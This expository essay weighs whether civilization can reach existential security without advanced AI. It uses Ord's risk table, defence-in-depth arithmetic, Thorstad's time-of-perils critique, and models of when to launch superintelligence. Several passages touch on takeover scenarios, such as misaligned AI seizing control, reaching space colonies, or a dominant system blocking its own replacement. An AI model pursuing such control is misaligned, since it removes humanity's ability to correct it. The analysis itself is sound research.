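# Can Civilization Survive Existential Threats Without Advanced AI? Non-AI Routes Compared with AI-Dependent Strategies

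## The threats, and the two kinds of strategy for meeting them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition also covers a collapse of civilization with no recovery and, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), certain dystopias. A laboratory-made virus that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Covid-19 may have killed more than 25 million people, but it does not count because it did not drastically reduce humanity's long-term prospects.

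Researchers have studied existential threats for several decades and still disagree about how to reduce them. Some AI developers and philosophers argue that only advanced AI can, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. The alternatives include treaties and better institutions, forecasting, clean air and vaccines, food reserves, and attempts to raise human intelligence. The dispute is complicated by the fact that many lists of threats place advanced AI itself near the top.

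### Prevention, containment and recovery

Both sides want existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he compared achieving it to putting out the current fires and then making sure fire no longer poses a serious threat.

Asteroids are probably the closest thing to an example of a threat met without advanced AI. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, Ord says astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometers across, and about 95% of the roughly 920 that are between one and 10 kilometers across. None of those they have tracked will hit Earth in the next century. Astronomers did this with telescopes and orbital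 mechanics, without advanced AI. But detection is only half a defense, because every deflection method engineers have proposed works only on asteroids smaller than the ones that could end civilization.

Security of this kind requires resilience, meaning the ability to prevent a catastrophe, contain it once it begins, and recover from it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats these as three layers, and a threat has to get through all of them to kill everyone. (The paper calls the second layer "response" and uses "resilience" only for the third.) Against an engineered pandemic, prevention might mean stopping a terrorist group from making the virus. Containment means detecting the outbreak early and slowing its spread. Recovery depends on shelters, stored food and isolated communities that the virus never reaches.

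The framework has a simple formula behind it. If *c* is the chance that a threat gets past prevention, *g* the chance that the resulting catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, the overall chance of extinction is

*p = c × g × e*

If the three probabilities are 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, their product is 1 in 1,000, and halving any one of them reduces it to 1 in 2,000. The next dollar should therefore go to whichever probability is cheapest to halve. As the cheap improvements in one layer run out, that usually means spending on all three. A large asteroid is an exception because hardly anything could keep the damage local after it struck, so the money should go to detection, deflection and food supplies.

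The formula also explains why a plan that only helps survivors can be worth as much as one that prevents the disaster. The formula works less well for opponents that can plan. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include both hostile AI and human groups that want to kill everyone in this class, since such adversaries could anticipate the shelters and search for them.

A second distinction is between state risk and transition risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. For example, each further year with large nuclear arsenals adds another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk, also called step risk, is the one-off risk of going through a change, such as the first launch of a superintelligent system. Bostrom drew the distinction in 2014, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies it to the question of when to build such a system. Delay adds to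 state risk but can reduce transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

Some threats don't fit neatly into either category. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts synthetic biology among the step risks because the danger arrives with a new technology. But once the tools to build a pandemic virus have spread, someone could use them in any year, so the danger accumulates over time, much like that of nuclear war.

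Even a modest state risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it lasts long enough. A species that faced a 1% chance of extinction every century would have about two chances in a billion of lasting 2,000 centuries, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Ord concludes from this record of survival that the natural risk must be far below 1% per century, and probably below 1 in 2,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the objection that the record comes from before modern civilization, whose own fragilities might make a natural disaster worse. No comparable record exists for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI.

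### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each threat will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Threat | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
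| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI is AI whose goals differ from those people intended. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he reached 1 in 10 by multiplying a roughly 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. For his total of 1 in 6, Ord assumes that the world will recognize the dangers and act on them. If the world mostly keeps ignoring them, he puts the total at about 1 in 3.

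By these estimates, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all other natural risks add up to a surprisingly small risk, roughly 1 in 300. Excluding unaligned AI, the total risk is about 9%, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics and from technologies that are immature or not yet imagined. A strategy for surviving without advanced AI would have to deal mainly with those. However, the estimate for nuclear war understates what war contributes, because Ord reckons that conflict between great powers adds more than a percentage point to the century's risk by making other catastrophes more likely.

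All of these figures are the philosopher Ord's own judgments. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep them separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that a reader could accept all of his evidence without accepting the numbers. In the table's caption, he writes that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower." MichaelA, a sympathetic reader, suspected in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. MichaelA also found it unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers only systems that seize power or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

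Other researchers differ widely from Ord. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes Ord's total as partly guesswork and cites critics who find the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. One earlier study called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low," which is hard to reconcile with Ord's 1 in 30. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, close to Ord's total, but its respondents were also guessing, and people in a small field influence one another. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, have given much lower figures for extinction. The ranking of the threats is probably more reliable than any single number, but it also rests on judgment.

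Ord has not published a revised table. In his 2024 talk, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and a collapse in funding for arms control work. He called the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. In a November 2025 podcast interview, *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described the case for existential risk from AI as "certainly less speculative now," but gave no new figure.

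### Where the line runs

A non-AI route, such as filtering the air in schools and offices, reduces risk in a way that would still work if AI progress stopped, even if AI could improve it. An AI-dependent strategy, such as handing the research on controlling superintelligence to AI systems, fails if capable AI is unavailable or untrustworthy.

Many real projects use some AI, so it is more useful to ask what would be left of a project without AI than whether it uses any. For example, Ord describes disease surveillance by metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or airport air. A new pandemic might show up as an unfamiliar sequence that becomes exponentially more common from week to week, perhaps before anyone has symptoms. Some people would call the statistical model that detects this growth AI, but it is a narrow curve-fitting tool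 that the laboratory could keep using without any further progress in AI. The system is therefore a non-AI route. If a more capable model later made it faster or more sensitive, AI would be a complement to the route. AI is a substitute only where it does the same job in place of the route.

Using an AI assistant to write the laboratory's software does not change the classification either, because the finished program runs without the assistant and engineers could have written it by hand, more slowly. This holds as long as people can still maintain the program. If it grows so large and changes so fast that only an AI system can repair it, the laboratory has come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should.

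Plans built on existing AI systems are the hardest to classify. Like non-AI routes, they would survive a halt in AI progress, but they would fail if the systems turned out to be untrustworthy. It makes more sense to count them as AI-dependent, since a plan that relies on an untrustworthy model is at risk whether the model is new or old.

The question has become more practical as AI has improved. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, although the methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

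### The AI-dependent program

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the AI-dependent approach as a program of work. They claim that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, and they want to use some of that progress to reduce the risks. They sort the useful applications into three groups, for working out what to do, agreeing on it, and doing it.

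**Epistemic applications** help people anticipate future developments. An AI forecasting system with a strong track record might warn governments about a new technology and its strategic consequences in time for them to prepare. If rival governments trusted the same system, it could also bring their expectations closer together.

**Coordination applications** help groups reach and keep agreements. Sometimes every party would accept a treaty if it could be sure the others would comply, but none will let foreign inspectors into its secret facilities. An AI inspector that could report violations and reveal nothing else might make agreement possible. A treaty is AI-dependent if the parties would sign it only with such an inspector, but if human inspectors would be enough, the AI complements an ordinary treaty.

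**Risk-targeted applications** address a particular danger. The main example is automated research into alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that if AI could do this research, a problem that human researchers had no hope of solving in time might become solvable with enough computing power. They also include AI-assisted disease surveillance, which shows that the same project can count as an AI-dependent or a non-AI strategy, depending on how much of the work the AI does.

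Because companies will build many of these tools anyway, a deliberate push may not speed them up by much. Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. The gain may be only weeks or months for some tools, and perhaps years for those with little commercial appeal. But Forethought argues that even small gains can matter, because they can change the order in which capabilities arrive. For example, if AI able to help design a pandemic virus were a year away and a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA were 15 months away, attackers would have the advantage for three months. Bringing the screening system forward by six months would put it in place three months before the AI arrived.

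To gain that time, they propose collecting the training data a particular tool needs, building the software around existing models, persuading whoever controls computing power to use it for defense, and removing obstacles to adoption such as poor interfaces or lack of trust. A group can usually do these things without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require broad agreement. The authors think perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

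The argument about order is persuasive, but it does not favor AI in particular. Installing clean air systems before the dangerous capability arrives would also improve the order, and so would an agreement that held the capability back. The case for the AI tools depends on their being quicker or easier to put in place than those alternatives. It also depends on people using them. A screening system protects nobody until the companies that make DNA adopt it, and better AI alone will not make them adopt it.

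Forethought also warns about its own proposals. Tools that help people coordinate could help a small clique take power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort, with each side trying to be the first to make a credible threat. They might also let humanity lock in certain choices before it is wise enough to make them well. Such a lock-in could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

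## The argument that advanced AI is indispensable

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that AI tools would help humanity reduce existential risk. Some writers go further and hold that humanity cannot do without advanced AI. This stronger claim comes in four versions, and each needs different evidence:

1. No other route ever reaches existential security.
2. Other routes are too slow.
3. Only AI can defend against AI.
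4. A future without advanced AI is itself an existential loss, even if nobody dies.

### Who holds which version

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, mainly argues that other routes are too slow. He told *Time* that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). "It's almost like the cavalry," he added. "I think we need the cavalry today."

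Hassabis's example was climate change. He doubted that governments would act together soon enough to make a real difference, so he expected the answer to come from new technology, including energy sources that AI helps to develop. But Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at only 1 in 1,000 this century, so the example is weak evidence about the larger threats. AI is also a complement in this example, because a fusion reactor or a better battery would keep working if AI progress stopped.

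Hassabis told Perrigo that he loses sleep over whether countries, companies and researchers will agree on international standards for AI, which he thought might match human abilities within five to ten years. His plan to rely on AI therefore depends on the kind of cooperation that he doubts governments can manage on climate. Collective action has sometimes worked, as with the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but if it is generally too slow, that is a problem for his plan too.

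The blogger Scott Alexander, writing in 2023 about proposals to pause AI development, expected a future without AI to be "short and grim." He thought people would most likely kill themselves off with synthetic biology. If they didn't, he expected economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism and falling birth rates to wear institutions down. Genetic enhancement was the only other technology he knew of that could change this outlook, and he thought it would be even easier to ban than AI.

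Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Without AI, he saw a more than 50% chance that within a century humanity would be dead or well on the way to social collapse. The second figure includes outcomes less final than destruction, since a poor and badly governed world could still recover. Ord's estimates cover only existential catastrophes and total about 9% for the century, excluding unaligned AI. Alexander expected the decline to take a few generations to become a crisis, so he did not conclude that AI should arrive as fast as possible. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could lower the risk from AI without adding much to the risk of collapse.

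*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not humanity needs it. Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable." He reasons that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. This position is easy to confuse with the argument that AI is indispensable, but AI could be inevitable without being necessary for civilization's survival.

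If advanced AI is inevitable, that supports the idea that only AI can defend against AI. Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI because he sees no other way to protect them from autocracies that have it. He is less confident that well-behaved AI systems could keep badly behaved ones in check. AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so many systems might fail together, and even a few bad ones could use weapons that favor the attacker. He has some hope that defense can keep up with attack in cybersecurity but expects less in biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment. Several of the biological defenses he supports, such as screening DNA orders, disinfecting air with ultraviolet light and better protective equipment, are non-AI routes.

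The argument that AI is needed to defend against AI is also conditional. A country has a reason to build advanced AI if a rival will have it, but that is no reason for humanity to create the technology in the first place. The argument's strength therefore depends on whether an enforceable agreement not to build it is possible.

### The argument from stagnation

The fourth version of the argument is that a future without advanced AI is itself an existential loss. It comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, has set out this argument in detail.

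A permanent loss of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe, and the contributor argues that most of that potential lies in things like settling other star systems, mastering biology and ending material scarcity. These are practically out of reach without advanced AI, so a civilization that never builds it will stagnate. If such a civilization achieved 0.0000001% of its potential, it would be far closer to extinction, at 0%, than to a future that achieves 50%. Failing to develop AI would therefore be a loss roughly as large as extinction.

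The arithmetic is correct if the premises are true, but the premise about permanence is weak. A generation that decides against building advanced AI leaves later generations free to decide otherwise. The contributor also describes scientific projects that AI could greatly speed up and that might take millennia without it, but a project that takes millennia is still possible. If natural risks add up to 1 in 10,000 per century, as Ord estimates, a civilization that faced only those risks would last about a million years on average, which is long enough to complete many such projects.

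Human-made dangers could cut that time short, but then the argument is that progress without AI is too slow, which is the second version of the claim. Stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe only if something made it irreversible, such as a ban nobody could ever lift.

The argument also depends on a contested moral theory that adds up the value of all the lives that might ever exist, so that the loss of trillions of possible future people outweighs almost everything else. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or about civilization continuing in some recognizable form, would consider a stagnant world of eight billion people far better than an empty one.

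### What the case for AI has to assume

The claims that other routes are too slow or can never work are usually part of a longer argument for building advanced AI. Its premises are that background risk (the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from all sources other than the launch of superintelligent AI) is high, that aligned AI would lower it and keep it low, and that nothing else would do so in time, if at all.

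The danger from AI cannot count toward the first premise, because humanity could avoid it by not building the technology. That matters because unaligned AI makes up more than half of Ord's total. The remaining 9% per century is still alarming, but if it stayed constant humanity would have an even chance of lasting another seven centuries or so. Slow routes would have some time to work. (The level of background risk also affects how long it is worth waiting before launching superintelligence, a problem that Bostrom took up in a 2026 paper.)

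The second premise bundles together several others. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, examined a related argument: that reducing existential risk, especially from AI, is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI would then keep humanity safe for an immense future. Bernard found 18 premises that this might need. Six say that the present is dangerous, five that aligned AI would bring risk down and keep it down, five that the resulting future would be large and good, and two concern moral theory. The five about lowering risk are the ones that matter here:

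- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also eliminates the risk of misaligned AI.
- It remains aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actors ever control an AI that simply does what its developers intend.
- No unknown dangers are waiting that people and their AI systems would fail to handle.

Bernard does not say how likely each one is. The last three are probably the most doubtful, because each has to hold for all time. To stay aligned indefinitely, an AI system would have to resist every attempt to corrupt it and avoid drifting from human values over many versions. A good record over a few years would be weak evidence that it could. One lapse might put a powerful system in the hands of a terrorist group or a would-be dictator. No amount of checking could rule out unknown dangers, and new ones may keep appearing if technological progress has no limit.

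The premise about capability is more plausible, though not for every threat. An AI system might predict a supervolcanic eruption and still be unable to prevent it. Bernard thinks that great-power war may be harder to solve than the natural risks, and that AI could make it worse by speeding up arms races. Biological attack may be permanently easier than defense. AI would then have to stop anyone from ever using a biological weapon, and people might not tolerate the surveillance this would require.

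A long list of premises makes any conclusion look improbable. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.00038% chance of being true. At 75% each, it would have a 0.56% chance. The five premises about lowering risk would together have about a 3% and 24% chance, respectively. Bernard warns against taking such figures seriously, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI system able to solve every other existential risk would probably also be good at stopping rival systems and noticing new dangers. But some premises may be negatively correlated, because developers might have to give up some capability to keep a system aligned.

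The argument Bernard examined does not need the third premise, that nothing else would work, so the list omits it. The report even mentions space settlement and advanced technologies other than AI as possible ways out of the present danger. Anyone arguing that humanity should build advanced AI because it has no alternative must therefore defend the five doubtful premises and show that every other route fails.

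### Which safeguards need AI

The researcher Carl Shulman has briefly listed reasons to expect existential risk to fall close to zero within a few centuries, if civilization survives that long. The list first appeared in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the developments he listed do not depend on AI, though Shulman was arguing that lasting safety is likely and did not sort them that way himself.

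| Development on Shulman's list | Does it need advanced AI? |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology that protect people from natural disasters | No, although nobody can yet deflect the largest asteroids |
| Cheap, widespread detection, barriers and sterilization against biological threats | No. Genetic sequencing, air filters and ultraviolet lamps already exist |
| Technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | No. The main task is producing food with less sunlight |
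| Cheap local production, so that industry can regrow after a disruption | Unclear. It depends on how far narrower tools can automate manufacturing |
| Space colonization | Not in principle, but self-sufficient settlements are far off |
| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI | Yes, although the need arises only if someone might build misaligned AI |
| Stable policies, such as AI police that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years | Yes, for anything like that length of time |

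The non-AI developments include defenses against engineered pandemics, which Ord ranks as the largest specific threat after unaligned AI. This counts against the claim that only AI can reduce risk.

Keeping risk down is harder. Air filters stop a virus nobody has seen before, but not a weapon that works in some other way. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30. Stable policies are the most general safeguard on the list against such dangers, because they could stop people from building or using the weapon. Space settlements might also help by leaving survivors elsewhere. But Shulman's example of a stable policy relies on AI police, and it is hard to think of a human institution that could enforce one treaty for even a few thousand years. The case for needing AI is therefore stronger for permanent safety than for getting through the next few centuries.

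### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether anyone has good reason to expect permanent safety at all. His target is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

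*V = v(1 − r) / r*

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly 1,000. Halving the risk in this century, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before, gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%. Eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's worth, because the survivors would face the old odds again in the next.

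The time of perils changes this result. If the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in every century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of surviving both dangerous centuries from 64% to 65.6%. The safe period would last nearly 1,000 centuries on average, so the extra 1.6 percentage points are worth about 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably never reach safety.

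The argument therefore depends on the danger ending soon and the later risk being very low. Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting this, including an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, and finds none of them adequate. He points out that the present is dangerous because of new technology, and that future technology will probably be far more powerful. Without some further reason to think risk will fall, one might expect it to rise.

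Carl Sagan and Ord both hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce existential risk by enough. Wisdom might lead nations to unite. A world government would represent 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and fewer than seven times as many as China or India. It would therefore have at most 20 times as much reason as such countries to prevent a catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis requires a much larger change. Wisdom might also make governments more patient. Governments have experimented with citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

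The argument about unity seems hasty, because having 20 times as much reason to act does not limit the reduction in risk to a factor of 20. Countries build nuclear and biological weapons largely because they fear one another, and a truly unified world would lose most of that motive. But Thorstad is right that the optimists have not shown how the world could become that unified.

He has a simpler objection to space settlement. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's estimates natural risks are a very small part of total existential risk. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligent system that had taken over Earth, and someone who released a deadly virus on Earth might also carry it to the colonies. Settling many star systems would give better protection because of the distances between them, but that will take thousands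 of years.

How much this matters depends on how long civilization is supposed to last. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* shows that even a 0.001% risk of extinction per thousand years would leave humanity only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years. A risk of 0.1% per century is far too high for that, but it would give civilization about a 90% chance of surviving another 10,000 years. Non-AI routes might therefore achieve what most people mean by survival even if they never made civilization safe enough to last a billion years.

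### Rendall's reply and the problem of permanence

Thorstad largely left AI aside. In a footnote, he says he will not address the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by placing civilization under a single entity able to manage every existential risk, because the argument raises too many questions to settle in one paper. Matthew Rendall (2024) wrote in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that this omission "puts a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument.

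In a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argues that superintelligence poses a risk mainly once, during the transition to it, so a model that applies the same risk to every century gives too low a chance of long-term survival. If a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors, it might neutralize the other existential risks for good.

In the post, Rendall suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something, such as AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called it a subjective judgment.

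Even a small chance of lasting safety can make it worthwhile to reduce risk now. In Thorstad's two-century example, suppose there is only a 10% chance that the risk ever falls to 0.1%. Cutting the current century's risk by a tenth is then worth a little under two centuries instead of 16, and it would be worth more if the later risk were lower still. Shulman similarly argues that the safest possible futures last so much longer than the others that they dominate the average. This reasoning supports trying to reduce risk, but it gives little support to the expectation that AI will save civilization, because the example still assumes a 90% chance of never reaching lasting safety.

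Rendall suggested that some space colonies might cut off all contact with the rest of humanity, and that a misaligned AI on Earth could not spread to them by radio if nobody was listening. A commenter replied that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably reach the colonies too, since a present-day spacecraft can get to Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an attacker would need a strange set of motives to bother, but the commenter answered that it might want the colonies' resources.

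Rendall's reply offers a possible way to fill the gap in Thorstad's paper, but the case for an AI route still needs an explanation of why risk would stay low. In one respect, this may even be harder to explain with AI. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, which would bring the next dangerous technologies sooner, along with the defenses against them. Bernard likewise describes a future in which aligned AI raises existential risk by speeding up fields such as bioengineering.

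An AI route has the advantage of suggesting how safety could become permanent. Software can apply the same rules for as long as someone maintains the machines, and a system with a lasting lead over its rivals could stop anyone from replacing it. That lead would also protect a tyranny or badly chosen rules. Human institutions offer no comparable permanence because each generation has to renew them, though this also gives each generation a chance to correct the last one's mistakes.

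## How background risk changes the best time to launch superintelligence

Even someone who is sure that humanity will one day need superintelligence has to decide when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but it also leaves people exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Clean air, food reserves and better treaties affect this decision because they make waiting less dangerous.

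### The cost of one more year

Binder published the simplest model of when to launch superintelligence in 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as weighing background risk, which accumulates, against the one-off risk of the launch.

Suppose background risk is a constant *b* per year. The chance that humanity survives a wait of *t* years is then e^(−*bt*). Let *r* be the launch risk, meaning the chance that the launch itself causes an existential catastrophe, and suppose that safety research lowers it at a rate *g*. If *g* is 0.1, research removes about a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all other existential risk for good. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is therefore

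*P = e^(−bt) × (1 − r)*

Another year of waiting costs *b(1 − r)*. This is the chance that something destroys humanity during the year, multiplied by the chance that the launch would otherwise have gone well. The year also lowers the launch risk by *gr*. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost, so the best time to launch is when they are equal:

*gr = b(1 − r)*

Solving for *r* gives the launch risk at which humanity should stop waiting:

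*r = b / (b + g)*

If the launch risk starts at *r₀*, it takes ln(*r₀*/*r*)/*g* years to get there.

For example, suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and *g* is 0.1. Ord's estimates for all existential risks except unaligned AI total about 9% per century, or roughly 0.1% a year. Suppose non-AI measures could cut this to 0.02% a year, or about 2% per century.

| Choice | Wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of surviving wait and launch |
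|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | None | 20% | 80% |
| Best launch date if background risk is 0.1% a year | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| Best launch date if background risk is 0.02% a year | 46 years | 0.2% | 99% |

Most of the improvement from 96% to 99% comes from the first 30 years being safer. If humanity cut background risk but still launched after 30 years, its chance of survival would be 98.4%. The extra 16 years of safety research add only about half a percentage point.

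With the same launch risk and rate of safety progress, background risk would have to reach 2.5% a year to justify launching at once, which means a more than 90% chance of catastrophe within a century. Even if all of the 50% risk that Scott Alexander saw in a century without AI were a risk of existential catastrophe, the best wait would be about 11 years.

A single country might launch sooner than is best for humanity, because it also cares about its own survival. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept a launch risk of 9% and wait only eight years. Safety research can backfire if it brings the risk down to a level that such a government would accept. If a new technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%. Treaties that make governments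 feel safer could therefore delay a dangerous launch, even if they don't cover AI.

### Comparing the risks with Ord's figures

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the same two risks using Ord's estimates. Its guesses are that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. Natural, nuclear and environmental threats together add only about 0.003% a year, so a year of waiting removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

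The paper is more tentative about engineered pandemics and other dangerous new technologies. Ord's estimates of these risks add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for unaligned AI. The paper concludes that launching superintelligence sooner might reduce total risk if these technologies are more dangerous than AI or becoming more so.

But comparing the totals is misleading, because the best launch date depends on how much each risk changes with another year of waiting. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is 0.08% a year, less than a tenth of the one percentage point that a year of safety research is supposed to remove.

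The risk could also come all at once. If the tools to make a pandemic virus were going to spread in five years, and superintelligence could arrive in four, the case for hurrying would be stronger. The paper considers this strategy but warns that it would leave less time for alignment research. It favors slowing down the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones.

The steady gain of one percentage point a year is also doubtful. Getting from 2% to 1% would probably be harder than getting from 50% to 49%. Binder's model is more realistic here because the yearly gain shrinks along with the launch risk until waiting is no longer worthwhile.

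### Is launching ever unavoidable?

If background risk stays constant, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence however dangerous the launch is, because even a 99% chance of disaster is better than certain destruction. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Cutting the risk to 0.02% a year raises the chance of surviving 10,000 years to 14%, but the chance of survival still shrinks toward zero over longer periods.

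This reasoning fails if background risk falls quickly enough. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 50 years. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.07 over an endless future, so humanity has a 93% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Launching superintelligence is worthwhile only if the launch risk is lower than the background risk still to come, so a launch risk that stays at 10% would never be worth taking.

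If the launch risk instead started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, launching after about 35 years would raise the chance of survival from 93% to about 97%, so superintelligence would help but would not be essential.

The claim that no other route ever reaches existential security therefore means that, without superintelligence, background risk never falls fast enough for its total over all future years to stay finite. This seems very hard to prove, because it depends on technologies and institutions that don't yet exist.

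The claim could also be true without mattering much. Suppose background risk starts at 0.1% a year and falls to half that after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. Added up over time, these yearly risks grow without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that humanity has about a 40% chance of lasting a million years.

### How growing richer could lower the risk

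Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe one way that background risk might fall fast enough. In their main model, better technology makes people richer but also more able to destroy themselves. A planner decides how much of the new wealth people consume and how much they give up for safety, whether by paying for pandemic detection or by banning dangerous products. The yearly risk is

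*risk = k × A^α × x^β*

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume, and *k* is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. This means that a society can always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all of its new wealth on safety.

At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly, and the risk rises as technology improves. Once people are richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve," after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

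Whether the total risk stays finite depends on how quickly people lose interest in consuming more. If they lose interest quickly, the yearly risk eventually falls exponentially and humanity may survive indefinitely. If they lose interest slowly, the yearly risk settles at a constant level. In the borderline case, the yearly risk falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to keep the total finite.

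In one simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk of a human-made existential catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and starts falling in about 25 years, giving humanity a 65% chance of avoiding one forever. They chose some of the parameters to make the pattern easy to see, so the 65% figure is not a forecast. But the simulation does show how total risk could stay finite without superintelligence.

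The model requires technology to keep improving. If progress stopped, the yearly risk would stay above zero and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again. With the simulation's parameters, growth could slow to about 0.6% a year after 1,000 years and the yearly risks would still add up to a finite total. People who expect civilization to stagnate without AI might doubt that even this slow growth would continue.

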